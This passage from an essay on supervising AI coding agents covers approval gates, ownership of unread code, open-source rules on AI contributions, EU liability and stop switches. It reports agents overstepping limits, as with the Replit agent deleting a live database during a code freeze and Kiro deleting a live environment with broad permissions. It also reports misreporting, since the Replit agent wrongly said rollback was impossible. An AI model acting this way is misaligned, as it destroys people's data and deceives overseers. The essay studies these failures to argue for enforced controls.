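The agent can do the first four steps alone, as long as the comparison finds no differences, because the shop can return to the old field at any time. A person approves the fifth step. The agent's database account shouldn't allow deletions, so that the agent can't perform this step by mistake. Splitting the work this way takes longer, but the agent does most of the extra work.

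The login system needs the most human time because the later safeguards are weaker there. Customers complain if they can't log in, but an intruder who gets in has good reason to keep quiet, so a staged release may show nothing unusual while someone copies the customer list. Switching the feature off won't undo the theft. The shop should have two people read the change before the merge, at least one of whom knows the login code, and it could also pay someone to try to break in.

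### Failures at Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database of executives' contacts. The investor Jason Lemkin had been building an app with it for nine days, according to a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Tom's Hardware reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when no changes are allowed. Lemkin had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

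Lemkin's human gate was only an instruction to the agent. The agent still had access to the database, and nothing outside it enforced the instruction. An enforced gate would very probably have helped, since Lemkin had forbidden all changes and had every reason to refuse this one. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data. Replit responded by automatically separating the development and live databases, improving its rollback system, and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because it protects the data even if the agent ignores every instruction.

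In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Financial Times reporting quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer. Kiro normally needed approval from two people, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected (Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*).

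Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon is right that the permissions were at fault, but that doesn't rule out the agent as a cause, because an engineer with the same permissions would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system. A gate existed but didn't apply in this case. A second person who read the word "delete" might well have stopped the deletion, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Giving an agent fewer permissions than the person who uses it would also help.

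Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one in which customers had trouble checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report that an internal note had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes of a recent run of incidents. Amazon disputes much of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

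The company also denies that it introduced new approval rules. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Both could be true, since friction can also mean slower releases or more automatic checks.

If Amazon's account is correct, a person was already in the loop, because the engineer read the advice and acted on it. A senior colleague's approval would have helped only if that colleague knew the wiki page was out of date. Removing old pages would help every engineer and agent who might read them. Amazon also concedes that its systems let one team's error spread too far, which is a design problem, not a supervision problem.

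An agent can also harm people outside the company that runs it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes how an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests.

### Answering for a change without having read it

The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for it. On a team where some changes need no human approval, that person may not have read the code.

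A person can be responsible for a software change they didn't write, just as a restaurant owner answers for a case of food poisoning without having cooked the meal. We think that's fair to the restaurant owner because they chose the cook, set the rules for the kitchen and can close it. For the same reason, someone who owns a software change should be able to decide what checks it goes through, refuse to merge it, and switch it off afterwards.

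Code that nobody has read causes problems when it fails, even if someone owns it. Osmani recounts HumanLayer co-founder Dex Horthy's experience with a code factory that ran for about four months without anyone reading the code. Finding out what had gone wrong took painstaking manual work. An owner who hasn't read the code can roll it back within minutes, but may not be able to repair it. Rollback is enough for a page footer, but somebody has to understand the code behind a database migration that can no longer be reversed.

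The rule also doesn't cover changes that an agent merges itself, as Codex often does on the OpenAI team that gave up hand-written code. No person lands these changes, so the company has to name an owner some other way. The obvious choice is the person who assigned the task. For background agents that start their own tasks, the owner could be whoever turned them on.

A company risks assigning responsibility to someone who can't influence the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, an engineer might have to approve 80 changes a day, with five minutes for each and a complaint from a manager after every refusal. If one of the changes leaks customer data, the company can blame the engineer who approved it, and the people who set the quota don't have to explain themselves.

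A company can look for this problem in its own records. If an approver hasn't refused anything in six months, either the changes were all good or the approver has no real say, and planting a few faults would help show which. The company can also ask whether the approver could have known about a missed fault, had time to find it, and had the power to stop the change without being punished. If the answer to any of these is no, responsibility belongs to whoever designed the process.

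### Rules for open-source contributions

This problem is harder for open-source projects, because they accept code from strangers whom they can't supervise or dismiss. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, must add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only people can legally make that certification. The person who submits AI-written code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it.

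Unlike the Claude Code team, Linux requires the person who is responsible for a change to have read it. The difference makes sense because Anthropic can watch its own program after release and switch a feature off, while the Linux developers can't roll back a fault on millions of other people's machines. The rule also shifts work from volunteers to contributors, who have to read their agents' code before asking anyone else to.

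*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Nobody can verify that they do, but a maintainer can ask a contributor to explain a change and can reject the work without a detailed review if the contributor doesn't understand it. Asking for an explanation is a better test than requiring a signature, although a contributor could still get the answers from an AI agent.

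Linux has had less success with labels. In 2026 it began asking contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 changes to one version carried the tag, though developers believed far more had involved AI. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. Linux no longer asks for the tag in its kernel documentation on AI assistants, but contributors should still describe how they used such tools.

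LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will now be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a serious defect. That would be useful to know, but a tag that most people omit couldn't have settled it either, because it would mainly have shown which contributors were honest.

Other projects refuse AI-written code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned it in 2024. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, followed in 2025 because its maintainers doubted that contributors could certify the code's origin. QEMU and Linux use the same certificate but drew opposite conclusions from it. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI-written contributions because of poor quality, copyright and licensing. Posch gives no count, and "most" seems too strong given how many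 pull requests from agents GitHub projects have merged.

### Legal liability

The law can assign responsibility differently, by holding the company liable regardless of who approved the change. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for software, including AI systems. It applies through member states' national laws to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects it introduces later through an update. A court can presume a defect under certain conditions if the case is so technical that the victim would have great difficulty proving it.

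A manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by showing that an engineer approved the code, or that no person saw it. This weakens one argument for human review, since a victim can sue the manufacturer whether or not a person signed off. It also gives manufacturers a better reason to pay for checks that work, because they bear more of the cost of the damage.

The directive leaves large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial losses don't count. A customer whose photos vanish after a faulty update may have a claim, but one who is refunded €10 instead of €40 has to rely on the contract with the shop or on consumer law. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, so liability under the directive falls on a company that builds a library into its product, not on the volunteer who maintains the library.

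Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* looks at StrongDM, the company whose AI team neither writes nor reviews code. The essay asks who would be liable if StrongDM's security software let an intruder in: the engineers who designed the software factory, the company that made the model, or the company that sold the product. It argues that no regulatory framework addresses this way of making software. That is too pessimistic for consumers in the EU, where the product liability directive covers a defective product however the manufacturer made it.

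But StrongDM's customers are businesses, and the essay makes a good point about their contracts. Software companies still disclaim nearly all liability, in the same words whether fifty engineers read the code or nobody did. The essay suggests that a seller could instead promise a certain test score and disclose how it tested the software. No one seems to do this yet, partly because insurers don't know how to price the risk. Customers would also need some way to judge the score, since a seller that writes its own test scenarios can make them easy.

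### The right to stop an agent

Someone responsible for an agent needs to be able to stop it. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

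Training a model to accept a shutdown is worthwhile, but it shouldn't be the only protection. Lemkin's code freeze depended on the agent following it, and it failed. A company can also cut off an agent's access to the database, the payment system and the internet, using a program the agent can't change.

The people likely to notice a problem first need access to the off switch. Customer support might notice at three in the morning that refunds are going out twice, hours before any engineer does. If only engineers can use the switch, support has to wake one up. The shop can let anyone on duty stop an agent or a feature but require an engineer to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually costs much less than a night of double refunds.

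Stopping an agent can do damage if it leaves a job half finished. An agent stopped after converting 20,000 of 48,000 refund amounts from euros to cents leaves a database in which "40" could mean €40 or 40 cents. Databases have long offered transactions, which prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the work is too large for one transaction, the agent can record its progress and keep the old data in place until the end, as in the shop's migration. Whoever presses the stop button then doesn't have to know what the agent is doing at that moment.
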